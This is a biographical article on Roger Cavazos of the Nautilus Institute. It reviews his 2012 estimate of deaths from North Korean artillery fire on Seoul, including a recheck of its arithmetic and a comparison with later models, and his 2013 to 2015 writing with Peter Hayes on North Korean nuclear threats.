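# Roger Cavazos: From US Army Officer to Nautilus Institute Associate

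## Army career, education and the move to Nautilus

Roger Cavazos is a retired United States Army officer who published analyses of military and nuclear risk on the Korean peninsula between 2012 and 2015. His 22 years in the Army included intelligence and policy posts, and he spent the last 12 working mainly on US policy toward China and Taiwan. He then became an associate of the Nautilus Institute for Security and Sustainability, a research organisation in Berkeley, California.

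North Korea keeps thousands of guns and rocket launchers near the Demilitarized Zone, which has divided the two Koreas since the 1953 truce and lies close to Seoul, the South Korean capital. In *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, Cavazos (2012) estimated how much harm the guns could do to the city. The following spring, *Rattling the American Cage* (Hayes and Cavazos, 2013) examined a run of nuclear threats from North Korea, which has had nuclear weapons since 2006. Cavazos and Peter Hayes, the director of Nautilus, also wrote a chapter on weapons of mass destruction for Hayes and Yi's *Complexity, Security and Civil Society in East Asia* (2015).

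Intelligence officers normally write for readers with security clearances, but after retiring, Cavazos worked from publicly available material, published his method along with his results, and invited readers to dispute both. A later Nautilus Institute study, *Assessing the DPRK's KN-09 300 mm Multiple Rocket Launcher System*, cites his artillery study for casting "great doubt" on North Korea's ability to destroy Seoul.

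Nearly everything on record about Cavazos's experience comes from short biographical notes that Nautilus and other publishers printed beside his writing. This matters because the authority of his work rests partly on that experience. Writers usually supply such notes themselves, so they are close to self-description. The notes agree on the main points, but this is weak confirmation because they probably share one origin.

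### Nautilus, NAPSNet and the title of associate

Nautilus has worked for many years on problems that cross borders, including the spread of nuclear weapons, the risk of nuclear war, energy supply and climate change. It has staff in the United States, South Korea and Australia. In the preface to their book, Hayes and Yi describe its approach as a move from solving problems one at a time to solving several together. They concede that the institute's earlier projects mostly treated each issue separately. The book includes a chapter of military analysis that Cavazos, a retired officer, wrote with Hayes, as well as chapters on green economies and cities.

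The institute publishes through the Nautilus Peace and Security Network, or NAPSNet. The series includes special reports, such as the 2012 artillery study, and a policy forum for comment on current events. NAPSNet also has a weekly report that presents articles in six categories: security in the Australian region, nuclear deterrence, energy security, adaptation to climate change, North Korea, and governance and civil society. A team of contributors picks the items, and each week one author adds a short blog post on the links between them. Cavazos apparently belonged to that team for a time, since he signed an undated piece, *DPRK: Clarity – a Spiral Slower*, as "NAPSNet Contributor". (DPRK stands for Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name.)

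Nautilus seeks a diversity of opinion in order to find common ground, and its special reports and policy forum essays carry a disclaimer that the views in them do not necessarily reflect its official position. The arguments Cavazos made in them are therefore his own, or his and Hayes's.

Nautilus does not define the title of associate in Cavazos's profile, but its use suggests an outside expert with a standing connection to the institute. Sino-NK, a website on China, North Korea and the border between them, called him a "Non-resident Associate" in the note to Cavazos (2012), a shorter version of the artillery study in *Korean Peninsula*. Nautilus keeps his profile with those of other associates in the "network" part of its website. It also has senior associates, such as the energy analyst David von Hippel, and executives, such as Hayes and his deputy director Joan Diamond. Cavazos held the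 title while also consulting and writing for Sino-NK, so it was probably not a full-time job. It is unknown whether the position carried pay, fixed duties or a term.

### Education and service

The fullest account of Cavazos's career is Nautilus Institute's undated profile, *Roger Cavazos*. It lists a bachelor's degree from the United States Military Academy at West Point and a master's degree from Troy State University in Alabama, but gives no subject or year for either. Troy State became Troy University in 2005, so he probably earned the master's degree before then, while still in the Army.

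Cavazos served in "the then Federal Republic of Germany", South Korea and China. Nautilus says these postings gave him insight into "finding common ground across various cultures and outlooks". The order and length of the postings are not on record, nor are his units, duties or rank at any stage, including retirement.

According to several of the notes, he served at the tactical, operational and strategic levels of war. The tactical level covers single battles and engagements, the operational level covers campaigns that link many battles and their supplies, and the strategic level covers a state's overall aims. An officer who has worked at all three has usually moved from field units to senior headquarters or government offices, though this is not documented for Cavazos. Hayes and Yi add in their list of contributors that he served "in the policy and intelligence communities".

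The description of the final 12 years of Cavazos's Army career is the most specific claim in the notes, but it also leaves the most open. Taiwan governs itself, China claims it, and the United States has long sold it arms while keeping formal relations only with Beijing. Many offices in the Pentagon, the Pacific commands, embassies and the intelligence agencies work on these relations, and the notes don't show which one employed Cavazos. The phrase "focused on U.S. policy" could equally describe an officer who drafted policy or one who supplied the intelligence behind it.

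Cavazos's career resembles that of a foreign area officer, the Army's specialist in the politics and armed forces of a particular region, who usually studies a language, serves in the region and then works on policy concerning it. The title does not appear in any of the notes, however. There is some indirect evidence outside the profile that he knows Chinese, since his job at Sino-NK in 2012 included covering Chinese scholars and media, which would be hard to do well without reading the language.

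### From the Army to Nautilus, by date

Cavazos first appears in connection with Nautilus at a workshop in Tokyo on 11 November 2011. According to Nautilus Institute's *East Asia Nuclear Security Workshop*, the meeting was meant to test proposals for a nuclear-weapon-free zone in Northeast Asia, a treaty area whose members agree not to have or host nuclear weapons. The organisers hoped to make the zone a policy option for the governments concerned by early 2013. Nautilus ran the workshop with the Maureen and Mike Mansfield Foundation and the Asia Pacific Leadership Network, and the Norwegian foreign ministry was among the funders.

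*Summary Report East Asia Nuclear Security Workshop* (Kampmark, Hayes and Tanter, 2012) records fifty participants, including two former prime ministers, Malcolm Fraser of Australia and Yasuo Fukuda of Japan. Morton Halperin of the Open Society Foundations gave the opening paper. Cavazos spoke in the session on conventional deterrence (discouraging an attack by threatening non-nuclear force), alongside speakers from Japan, China and South Korea. He discussed whether the military situation favoured a zone covering Korea and Japan, and the talk became the artillery study of the following June.

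The descriptions of him change from that meeting onward:

| Date | Source | Description of Cavazos |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Participant list in Kampmark and colleagues | Consultant on Northeast Asia, with his own firm |
| 26 June 2012 | NAPSNet artillery study by Cavazos | Consults on Northeast Asia security; "recently retired" from the Army |
| 1 August 2012 | Sino-NK essay by Cavazos | Retired from the Army; non-resident associate of Nautilus |
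| 4 April 2013 | NAPSNet essay by Hayes and Cavazos | Associate of Nautilus; retired US military intelligence officer |
| 2015 | Book by Hayes and Yi | 22 years in the Army, in policy and intelligence; former Minerva Initiative scholar |

No note gives the date he left the Army, but retirement in 2011 or very early 2012 fits the evidence. He had his own consulting firm in November 2011, so he had probably retired by then or was on leave at the end of his service, and Nautilus still called him "recently retired" seven months later. Counting back 22 years gives a start in about 1989 or 1990, which would also be roughly when he graduated from West Point, since cadets normally become officers on graduation. By the same arithmetic, his work on China and Taiwan began in about 1999 or 2000.

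The German posting is consistent with this. "The then Federal Republic of Germany" seems to mean West Germany, which ceased to be a separate state in October 1990, and an officer who joined in 1989 could have arrived before that. These career dates are all inferred, and would change if the figure of 22 years was rounded or if he had served as an enlisted soldier before West Point.

Cavazos probably became an associate in the middle of 2012. The Tokyo participant list identifies another guest, Colin Heseltine, as a Nautilus associate but Cavazos only as a consultant, so he is unlikely to have held the title then. Nautilus did not use the title for him in a June 2012 note either, but Sino-NK did five weeks later. The note may have omitted it, in which case he was appointed somewhat earlier. Either way, he seems to have first come to the institute as an invited speaker and joined its network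 afterwards.

The 2012 author notes do not mention Cavazos's intelligence background, which first appears in April 2013 in the note accompanying an essay on how to read North Korean threats. Nothing in the earlier notes contradicts it. Short author notes tend to include whatever is relevant to the article, and an intelligence career is closely relevant to that essay. The same habit may explain why the 2015 note omits his title of associate, although it lists a Nautilus email address for him.

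### The Minerva Initiative

The 2015 note is also the only one to mention that Cavazos had been "a Minerva Initiative scholar" at the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a University of California research institute at the San Diego campus. The Minerva Initiative is a US Defense Department programme that funds university research relevant to national security, mostly in the social sciences.

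At IGCC, the Minerva money supported the Study of Innovation and Technology in China. According to an author note on the website of the bookseller Abbey's, this is a multi-year research and training programme, directed by Tai Ming Cheung, that explores "China's technological potential". According to IGCC's *Tai Ming Cheung*, he is a long-time analyst of East Asian defence who worked in the region from the mid-1980s to 2002, at first as a journalist. He studies China's effort to become a leading power in science and technology, and a large part of his research is on the defence industry. The project published short research briefs with analysis and recommendations. It was still receiving Minerva funds through the US Army's research offices when Cheung (2018) published a brief in that series.

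Such a project would have suited a retired officer who knew Chinese and had worked on China for a decade. Cavazos was probably part of it during his time at IGCC, but this is a guess because the note does not name the project. It also lists no paper or brief by him, and "scholar" could mean a researcher, a visiting fellow or someone on the training side. The programme was running at some point between 2009 and 2014, because the bookseller's note describes a 2009 book as Cheung's most recent, and his next came out in 2014. Cavazos could have taken part in his last years of service or his first years out of it.

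### Interests, consulting and later work

The Nautilus Institute's undated profile of Cavazos lists conventional deterrence and information warfare as his main areas of focus. Information warfare involves seeking an advantage by disrupting, exploiting or manipulating an opponent's information and communications. The profile adds that he "keeps relatively current" on nuclear deterrence and space, although his joint publications with Hayes deal largely with nuclear weapons. Hayes, who had long worked on nuclear questions, may have brought that expertise to the partnership, and Cavazos his knowledge of armies and China, but the notes contain no account of how they divided the work.

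According to the profile, Cavazos also helped technology companies "reach across the Pacific", presumably to find partners or customers in Asia, using his contacts in the region and his Chinese. Nautilus names no clients. The business may be the firm under whose name he attended the Tokyo workshop, or a later development of it.

He also wrote for other outlets. East Asia Forum ran a version of the artillery argument in July 2012, and Sino-NK published another a few days later. He also wrote about maritime disputes for Sino-NK and coordinated its grants and conferences. In April 2013 *US News* carried a version of the essay on North Korean threats, and Cavazos and Hayes (2013) presented the same analysis in *North Korean and US Nuclear Threats*, published in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*.

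The last dated description of Cavazos is in the 2015 book. Sino-NK's *Staff* page listed six people in March 2026. Cavazos was not among them, and the page does not give the date he left. It is unknown whether he still consults or has taken another research post since 2015.

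## The 2012 report on North Korean artillery and Seoul

North Korea has repeatedly threatened to turn Seoul into a "sea of fire". In *Mind the Gap Between Rhetoric and Reality*, the study that grew out of his Tokyo talk, Cavazos concluded that its artillery could not do so. The guns could kill "many tens of thousands of people", far fewer than the millions in popular accounts, and start a war that would probably bring down the North Korean regime.

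Cavazos considered both a counter-force attack, aimed at South Korean troops and bases, and a counter-value attack, aimed at Seoul itself. He called the latter "a-strategic" because it would have no purpose except killing, and he thought it would point to desperation or a breakdown of leadership in Pyongyang. His public sources included a map of military sites that an amateur calling himself Planeman had compiled on Google Earth. Three outside experts commented on the drafts.

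### Six limits on the guns

North Korea had about 20,500 artillery pieces, rocket launchers and mortars, but Cavazos found only two types that could reach Seoul from behind the border. They were the Koksan, a 170 mm gun that can fire rocket-assisted shells 60 km, and a truck-mounted launcher for 240 mm rockets with a range of 35 km. Range was the first of his three primary factors because only about a third of Seoul lay within reach, and those areas were less crowded than the rest.

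The second factor was the number of guns. Cavazos assumed 500 Koksans and 200 launchers, since North Korea also had to defend Pyongyang and its other borders. He expected about two-thirds of them to fire at once, because a gun's first shot reveals its position. The third factor was shelter. Greater Seoul had 3,919 underground shelters with room for 20 million people, and most residents would be indoors or in transit when the first shells landed.

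The three secondary factors were duds, counter-battery fire and logistics. Cavazos put the dud rate at 25%, based on a North Korean attack in 2010. He estimated that North Korea would lose 1% of its guns per hour to air strikes and counter-battery fire, which targets guns that have revealed their position. To bring the rest of Seoul into range, the North Korean army would have to move south, exposing about 2,500 unarmoured supply vehicles a day on three narrow corridors. This would limit an invasion but would not weaken a barrage from the guns' existing positions.

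Cavazos based the loss rate on the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition destroyed 83% of Iraq's 3,110 artillery pieces in 42 days. That averages about 2% a day, but he reasoned that most of the fighting took four days, which raises the rate to about 20%. Including counter-battery fire and breakdowns, he put the total at 20% to 25% a day. He admitted that the comparison had many flaws. For example, many North Korean guns sit in shelters cut into hillsides, whereas Iraq's stood in open desert.

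### From rounds to deaths

The model is a single formula:

deaths = π × (lethal radius)² × exploding rounds × population density

In the formula, each exploding round kills everyone inside a circle and nobody outside it. The formula multiplies the total area of the circles by the population density.

For the counter-value volley, Cavazos assumed that 500 Koksans would fire four shells each, 100 older launchers 12 rockets each and 100 newer ones 22 each. That makes 5,400 rounds, or 4,050 excluding duds. With a lethal radius of 12 m, each round covers 452 square metres, and together the 4,050 rounds cover 1.83 square kilometres. At Seoul's average density of 16,188.9 people per square kilometre, that gives 29,661 deaths, or about seven per exploding round.

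This calculation assumes a worse attack than his own six factors support. It assumes that every weapon fires, although only two-thirds do in his table of results, and that the rounds fall across the whole city, although most of it was out of range. With two-thirds of the weapons firing, the same calculation gives about 19,800.

The estimate for the counter-force volley is based on 2,701 exploding rounds and a density of 3,000 people per square kilometre, which is typical of the areas north of the city. Cavazos described the victims as mainly soldiers, but the calculation uses the density of the general population, so it doesn't measure losses in barracks.

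Cavazos then estimated the deaths if the barrage continued for a day. With half the weapons firing at a slower, sustained rate, no weapons lost and no one taking shelter, it would kill 316,358 people. He called this an artificial worst case. He next assumed that 1% of the guns were lost each hour, that more than half of the people above ground had reached shelter after three hours, lowering the density to about 1,000, and that nearly everyone had some protection after about 12 hours. These assumptions reduced his estimate to about 65,000 deaths on the first day and 80,000 by the end of a week, when few of the long-range weapons would be left.

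These totals are easy to miss because the opening pages give only the first-volley figures, roughly 3,000 and 30,000. The totals are also for the counter-force case. Cavazos gave no full-day figure for sustained fire into the city, which would presumably be higher.

### Checking the arithmetic

Several numbers in the study don't follow from its inputs.

| Result | Figure in the study | Recalculated |
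|---|---|---|
| Counter-value volley, deaths | 29,661 | 29,661 |
| Counter-force volley, deaths | 2,811 and 2,881 | 3,666 |
| Sustained fire, exploding rounds per hour | 24,064 | 9,600 |
| First day without losses or shelter, deaths | 316,358 | 316,358 |
| First day with losses and shelter, deaths | 64,000 and 65,000 | About 75,000 in the first 12 hours |

Cavazos probably transposed the digits of 2,701, since 2,071 rounds would produce the figure of 2,811. The error in the hourly rate seems to be only in the text, since his daily total uses the correct 9,600. He did not show his hour-by-hour calculation of the 65,000, and his stated steps give a somewhat higher number.

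The passage on people in the open is more confusing. Cavazos wrote that the counter-value volley would kill 82,392 people if everyone stood outside. The formula gives that number with a radius of 20 m, so he seems to have used 20 m for people outdoors and 12 m for people under cover, though he never explained this. He then wrote that deaths would "change drastically" to 252,000 if most people were indoors. Shelter cannot triple the number of deaths, and his own table gives 29,661 deaths for a city whose residents are mostly at home or at work.

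He also used "casualties" and "fatalities" for the same numbers. Casualties normally include the wounded, who usually far outnumber the dead. The summary table lists "possible casualties" where the appendix lists fatalities, and his shorter essay on Sino-NK repeats "casualties". The formula counts deaths, so the numbers are better read as fatalities. None of these errors brings the total anywhere near a million.

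### The Yeonpyeong test

Cavazos tested the formula on North Korea's November 2010 shelling of Yeonpyeong, a South Korean island in the Yellow Sea. He entered 170 rounds, a radius of 8 m for the smaller shells, and 2,700 people living on 7 square kilometres. The formula predicted 13 deaths, but four people died. He suggested that bunkers, quick reactions or weak explosives might explain the difference, but could not determine which.

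A simpler explanation is that many of the shells missed the island or failed to explode. Anderson and Press (2025), in *Lost Seoul?*, a later model of an attack on the capital, note that only 80 of the 170 shells hit the island. According to Ju Hyung Kim, a South Korean defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, 20 of those 80 failed to explode. With 60 explosions, the formula predicts about five deaths. Kim puts the number fired at about 400 instead of 170, but the prediction is the same because both accounts have 80 shells landing.

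The formula therefore did better than Cavazos realised. Still, one attack with four deaths on a thinly populated island is weak support for a 12 m radius in a city of concrete towers.

### The same question in 2025

Nicholas Anderson and Daryl Press, political scientists at George Washington University and Dartmouth College, cite Cavazos often. They call his study the "best open-source, fully transparent analysis" of such an exchange and derive their own formula from his. They criticize it for predating modern South Korean counter-battery weapons and for treating counter-battery fire and sheltering superficially.

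Anderson and Press simulate an attack minute by minute. One part of their model counts North Korean rounds and the deaths they cause, a second removes guns as American and South Korean rockets hit them, and a third moves residents down stairwells and into shelters. They run the model for a surprise attack, an attack during a crisis, and a crisis in which the United States and South Korea strike first. Each run uses either "nominal" values, under which North Korean crews and weapons perform normally, or "realistic" ones, with 25% duds, slower crews and units that collapse after losing three-quarters of their strength.

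| | Cavazos, counter-value volley | Anderson and Press, realistic crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 500 guns, 200 launchers | 162 guns, 162 launchers |
| Effect of one exploding round | Kills everyone within 12 m | Kills 10% of people within 10 m |
| People per square kilometre | 16,188.9 | 31,862, falling as people take shelter |
| Counter-battery fire | None during the volley | Begins after 10 minutes |
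| Deaths | 29,661 | 2,573 |

In the realistic runs, a surprise attack kills 2,961 people and an allied first strike reduces the toll to 697. The highest toll in the six runs is 4,555, from a surprise attack with nominal values. Anderson and Press also ran 60,000 simulations with randomly varied inputs. For the realistic crisis, 90% of the results fell between 470 and 3,887.

Most of the gap between the two studies comes from the lethal radius. Killing everyone within 12 m is equivalent to killing a tenth of the people within 38 m, so each of Cavazos's rounds is about 14 times as deadly as Anderson and Press's at the same density. When Anderson and Press put 38 m into their own model, estimated deaths rise to about 37,000. They base their lower value on eight historical cases, including the German bombing of British cities, the siege of Sarajevo and the 2014 battle of Shuja'iya in Gaza. Those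 cases imply a radius of 3 to 5.7 m, which Anderson and Press doubled to be cautious. This is better evidence than Cavazos had, and his figure for the volley is probably several times too high.

The studies also differ in timing. In the realistic crisis, more than 2,000 people die almost at once, before anyone can reach a shelter or return fire. The next large volley comes about 35 minutes later, when many of the guns are gone and most people are under cover. This scenario has nothing like Cavazos's slow decline over a week, so the studies differ more than the comparison with 30,000 suggests.

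The newer model relies heavily on the assumption that guided rockets can destroy the hillside shelters. Anderson and Press tested this assumption by making half of the buried shelters immune for eight hours, which raised the model's death toll by about 300.

### Higher estimates and newer rockets

Other analysts rate the danger higher. *North Korean Conventional Artillery*, a 2020 report by Barnett and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimates that an hour of shelling would cause 87,600 to 130,000 casualties in Seoul, including 6,620 to 10,680 deaths. 19FortyFive (2020) quotes its warning that a bombardment would be difficult to stop once begun, and NBC Philadelphia quotes a passage saying that the guns let North Korea coerce the South even without chemical or nuclear weapons. RAND has not released its full model or data, so outsiders cannot check its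 figures as they can Cavazos's.

The difference between casualties and deaths is important because RAND's estimates imply 12 or 13 casualties for every death. At that ratio, the 29,661 deaths in Cavazos's volley estimate would mean more than 350,000 casualties, above the 250,000 that the US Defense Department warned of in 2006. His estimate contradicts claims that millions would die, but it is no more reassuring than the official warnings.

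His assumption about range is also dated. On 22 September 2026 North Korea tested a guided 240 mm rocket. State media gave it a range of 100 km on an ordinary trajectory and 115 km when gliding, according to Prokerala's *North Korea test-fires upgraded multiple-rocket launcher shells* (2026). The US edition of *Herald Economy* (2026), a South Korean business daily, said the test raised the threat to the capital area. The ranges are North Korea's claims, and the South Korean military was still analysing the rocket. In 2012 Cavazos had seen reports of a longer-range version but found no confirmation that it was in service.

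Such rockets put all of Seoul in range and let launchers fire from farther back. In Cavazos's counter-force estimate, moving the rounds from the northern areas to the city proper would multiply deaths by more than five. His counter-value figure would not change, since it already covers the whole city. In Anderson and Press's model, each extra launcher adds about 14 deaths, and accurate fire at the densest neighbourhoods raises deaths by as much as 25%. Those increases are serious, but they leave the total far below 100,000. Neither model includes the damage guided rockets could do to a power station or a command post.

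### What the model leaves out

Cavazos excluded panic because it is "almost impossible to predict or model". This is a fair reason, but the guns' main use in peacetime may be to cause fear. Zwirko (2026) reports in *North Korea says 240mm rocket's range upgraded to instill fear* that state media promised the new rockets would "constantly expose the enemy to extreme uneasiness and fear". In October 2026, North Korea placed artillery in plain view on the western border. The South Korean military identified it as old equipment, according to *N. Korean artillery deployed along western border not seen as new weapon* (The Korea Times, 2026), but observers still considered the move highly unusual.

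Missiles would add less to the death toll than artillery. Cavazos estimated that North Korea's 700 to 900 usable missiles together carried about a kiloton of explosive, and that firing them all would leave the country with nothing to threaten anyone with. In Anderson and Press's model, adding 38 short-range missiles to the attack causes about 45 more deaths.

His case for leaving out chemical and biological weapons is weaker. He argued that using them would be a-strategic because it would lead to the end of the regime. But he said much the same about shelling the city, and he modelled that anyway. Anderson and Press also leave out chemical weapons, but acknowledge that using them would significantly increase the deaths.

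### The case for a nuclear-weapon-free zone

Cavazos wanted the numbers to support a diplomatic proposal. If neither Korea could successfully invade the other, he argued, there was time to negotiate a nuclear-weapon-free zone covering Korea and Japan. North Korea would give up almost nothing and gain a security guarantee. Earlier zones had taken about three decades to establish after the first discussions, which usually began during a stalemate. He saw an opening in the region's elections and leadership changes in 2012, but warned that new leaders might also miscalculate.

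The claim that neither side could win is only half supported. Cavazos gives strong evidence that a North Korean invasion would fail. The army would have to reach Busan, some 350 km to the south, within 30 days, through corridors that narrow in places to 1 km. In one month it would need about as much energy as the country normally uses in eight, and it would probably run out of fuel and ammunition within two weeks unless it captured South Korean stores. Cavazos made no similar calculation for an invasion of the North. He described its defences as a "national fortress", but also expected a defeated North Korea to be unable to defend itself.

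In the Sino-NK essay, Cavazos expected the stalemate to last another decade, but a zone would need three. He suggested that a reunified Korea would have to hand any nuclear weapons to an existing nuclear power, but did not explain what North Korea would do with them before then or who would inspect the country.

His dismissal of a nuclear attack has aged worse than the rest of his argument. He set the possibility aside in 2012 because North Korea had detonated devices only under "pristine, completely controlled conditions" and had no good way of delivering one. Bennett, Choi and colleagues (2021) warned in *Countering the Risks of North Korean Nuclear Weapons* that even a few North Korean nuclear weapons could cause millions of fatalities. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the country had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier and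 30 in 2023, and enough fissile material for up to 90, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026). SIPRI bases its estimates mainly on observed forces and the fissile material a state is believed to have produced, as Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces*.

North Korea also adopted a policy in 2022 that allows it to use nuclear weapons first. Anderson and Press argue that because the artillery is weak, a war could quickly destroy it, and the regime might then turn to nuclear weapons to avoid collapse. They also argue that Seoul and Washington have a reason to attack early in a crisis, because an allied first strike would save lives. They expect calls for North Korea to disarm to "continue to fall on deaf ears". On this view, giving up nuclear weapons would deprive North Korea of the one deterrent it can rely on, which is far from the "almost no cost"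 of Cavazos's proposal.

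## Writing with Peter Hayes on the 2013 crisis and nuclear risk

Peter Hayes co-founded Nautilus in 1977 and has visited North Korea seven times. He and Cavazos published together from at least April 2013 to May 2016, and their joint texts do not show which of them wrote what. But according to Nautilus Institute, Hayes was already calling North Korea a "Stalker State" in 2006, because it used nuclear threats to pursue a security relationship with the United States. That part of their interpretation of the 2013 crisis probably came from him.

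### The crisis of spring 2013

*Rattling the American Cage* appeared on 4 April 2013, seven weeks after North Korea's third nuclear test. Hayes and Cavazos pieced together the following sequence from North Korean statements and press reports:

| Date in 2013 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | North Korea's party newspaper threatens to turn Seoul and Washington into a "sea of fire" with nuclear strikes |
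| 7 March | The foreign ministry threatens pre-emptive nuclear strikes |
| 16 March | North Korea rules out bargaining over its weapons while US nuclear threats and "hostile policy" last |
| 25 March | US B-52 bombers fly over South Korea |
| 28 March | US B-2 stealth bombers follow |
| 28 or 29 March | Kim Jong Un orders artillery and missile forces into "No 1 combat ready posture" |
| 31 March | US F-22 fighters join the exercises; the ruling party resolves to build the economy and nuclear forces together |
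| 1 April | North Korea's parliament issues a law on nuclear weapons |
| 2 April | North Korea says it will restart its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon |

Hayes and Cavazos dated Kim's order to 2 March but placed the party meeting of 31 March "three days later". Three days before the meeting was 28 March, and their footnote cites a state news report of 29 March, so the date they gave for the order is probably missing a digit.

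Hayes and Cavazos discounted most of the rhetoric and looked at what the two sides were doing. Despite Kim's order, North Korean forces had not visibly moved. The party had also announced in advance when and where its leaders would meet, which suggested that at least some of them did not expect an attack. There were also no US aircraft carriers near Korea. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in the Demilitarized Zone, the United States had sent both bombers and carriers. They thought Pyongyang would look for the same combination before a real American attack.

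They concluded from this that North Korea did not intend to attack the South, though an accident or miscalculation could still start a war. They also criticised the bomber flights. The United States meant the flights to reassure South Korea, but they gave hardliners in Pyongyang a perfect argument against dialogue.

Hayes and Cavazos were less convincing when they looked for hopeful signals. The party had called North Korea a "responsible nuclear weapons state" and promised to help prevent proliferation. They took this as a hint that Kim might still negotiate, and compared him to Richard Nixon, whose hard line gave him room to deal with an enemy. But in the same statement, which they attached in full, the party called the weapons "neither a political bargaining chip nor a thing for economic dealings".

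### Compellence or deterrence

Hayes and Cavazos described North Korea's nuclear strategy as "extortionate". They thought its main purpose was compellence, or using threats to make an adversary change its policy, rather than deterrence, because North Korea already had enough conventional forces to deter an attack. Kim also had domestic reasons, since he was a new leader who needed credentials of his own, and nuclear weapons might let him shrink the army and move soldiers into civilian work.

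They saw the same strategy in North Korea's disruption of the Kaesong Industrial Complex, where South Korean companies operated just north of the border. A rumour that the complex would close had shaken the South Korean stock market. Such pressure could lead Seoul to urge Washington to give way.

In *Why North Korean Nuclear Blackmail Is Unlikely*, the political scientist Denny Roy argues that North Korea's arsenal is basically defensive. North Korea faces a much stronger alliance, so it needs a large force to be confident that some weapons would survive a first strike. Threatening to use them to win concessions would not be credible, because carrying out the threat would destroy the regime. Roy notes that North Korea backed down in 1976, and again in 2015, when it asked for talks as its own deadline approached. He also quotes opposing views, including a RAND report's prediction that Kim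 will use long-range missiles to press for an end to sanctions.

The threats of 2013 fit Roy's account better than Hayes and Cavazos allowed. The "sea of fire" threat was conditional on the United States brandishing nuclear weapons, and Kim promised a nuclear answer to American "blackmail". Hayes and Cavazos wrote that North Korea "likely felt threatened" by the flights. They conceded that its conventional forces were falling further behind, which weakens the claim that it did not need a nuclear deterrent. But Roy mostly shows that blackmail would be a poor strategy, and North Korea may have tried it anyway. It wanted both protection and a change in US policy, and the same threats could serve both aims.

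The disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem, because Roy also thinks that flying nuclear-capable aircraft near North Korea strengthens Kim's commitment to nuclear weapons.

### The case for talks and what followed

"Talk is cheap, valuable, and entails no concessions," Hayes and Cavazos wrote. They wanted talks mainly for information, since neither government could judge the other's intentions from public threats. However, governments often regard a meeting as a concession in itself, and North Korea had reasons to mislead any envoy.

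A week later, in *Propaganda, Fire-Thrashing, and the Risk of North Korean First-Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Hayes and Cavazos (2013) examined a North Korean account of a limited war to occupy Seoul, in which nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction would neutralise the American forces. They judged the plan "mainly smoke and mirrors" given North Korea's conventional capabilities, but "truly alarming" if the leadership believed in it. This exposes a limit of the first article, because a lack of troop movements is good evidence about a government's immediate plans but not about how it expects a war to go.

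North Korea did not attack. One of Cavazos and Hayes's signals changed almost at once, when South Korea's defence minister said on 4 April that the North had moved a missile to its east coast, but the North did not launch it during the crisis. North Korea withdrew its workers from Kaesong that month, and the complex reopened in September. The forecast was right, but most Korean crises end without war, so one success only modestly supports the method.

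The hope that Kim would bargain over his weapons has fared worse. He met President Donald Trump in 2018 and 2019, but the talks collapsed, and North Korea has since insisted it will never give the weapons up.

### The nuclear laws of 2013 and 2022

Hayes and Cavazos took the law of 1 April 2013 more seriously than the threats, because a law is harder to reverse. It allowed nuclear use "only by a final order of the Supreme Commander", meaning Kim. He could give that order to repel an invasion or attack by a hostile nuclear state, or to retaliate. The law ruled out nuclear use against non-nuclear states unless they joined such an attack. The law was narrower than the foreign ministry's March threat of pre-emptive strikes, but it did not require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first.

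The September 2022 law goes further. According to Roy, it allows North Korea to strike first if it believes that an enemy is preparing to attack its leaders, even if that attack would use only conventional weapons. It also allows North Korea to launch "automatically and immediately" after an attack on Kim or on its command and control system, the people, rules and communications that a state uses to authorise or prevent nuclear use.

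Under the 2013 law, an enemy who killed Kim might have left nobody with the authority to order a nuclear strike. The new law closes that gap and makes such an attack less attractive. But it also raises the danger of a false alarm, since a communications failure could look like an attack and an immediate launch would leave no time to check. Outsiders do not know whether "automatically" refers to standing orders for officers or to some technical system.

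Roy traces the clause to South Korean discussion of strikes on the North Korean leadership. Hayes and Cavazos had warned in 2013 of this kind of problem, in which one side's deterrence can look like provocation to the other.

### Measuring complexity

Hayes and Cavazos (2015), in *Complexity and Weapons of Mass Destruction in Northeast Asia*, turned from a single crisis to the whole region. They argued that four trends together made nuclear next-use, the first use of a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, more likely over the following two decades:

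- The United States, Russia and China had stopped preparing for an imminent attack on one another and kept nuclear weapons more as insurance.
- Smaller states had acquired nuclear weapons because of conflicts with their neighbours.
- Terrorists and other non-state groups were seeking nuclear weapons or radioactive material.
- Better conventional weapons made it easier for great powers to intervene abroad, which gave weaker states a reason to build missiles that could reach them.

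Any one of these might be manageable. The danger came from their interaction, for example in a war between two small nuclear powers with great-power backers and terrorists nearby. The Cold War had mostly involved two sides that learned each other's rules. With even three sides, each must consider that another may be holding back in the hope that its two rivals will destroy each other. Hayes and Cavazos do not quantify the risk, and their forecast runs to about 2035.

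Later events have weakened the claim about the great powers the most. *Publications*, a list from the WMD Center at the US National Defense University, includes a 2023 paper on China's "dramatic buildup" of nuclear forces over the previous decade.

Hayes and Cavazos used a 2007 list from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, to show how complex the problem was. The list has 16 problems, four each on terrorism, new nuclear states, existing arsenals and the breakdown of international controls. It also has 20 possible solutions, such as securing nuclear material and ending the production of more. By their own "highly subjective" judgement, 13 of the problems and about 15 of the solutions applied to Northeast Asia. They gave the total as 29 out of 36, although 13 and 15 add up to 28.

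The slip is harmless, but the method is weak. The total depends on how Carnegie divided its list, so splitting one problem into two would make the world look more complex. It also counts remedies together with dangers and does not measure how the items affect one another, which is the core of the argument.

Their other measure is the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states, which does capture possible interactions. For *n* states it is:

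pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Seven states form 21 pairs, and Hayes and Cavazos counted 28 after adding North Korea. But they also wrote that there were nine nuclear-armed states, which would form 36 pairs. They said that eleven more states would raise the number from 21 to 136, but seven plus eleven is 18 states, which form 153 pairs; 136 is the figure for 17 states. They called the increase "exponential", but the number of pairs grows more slowly than that, roughly with the square of the number of states. Their basic point still holds despite these errors, though many pairs, such as Britain and France, pose no danger.

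### How a nuclear weapon might next be used

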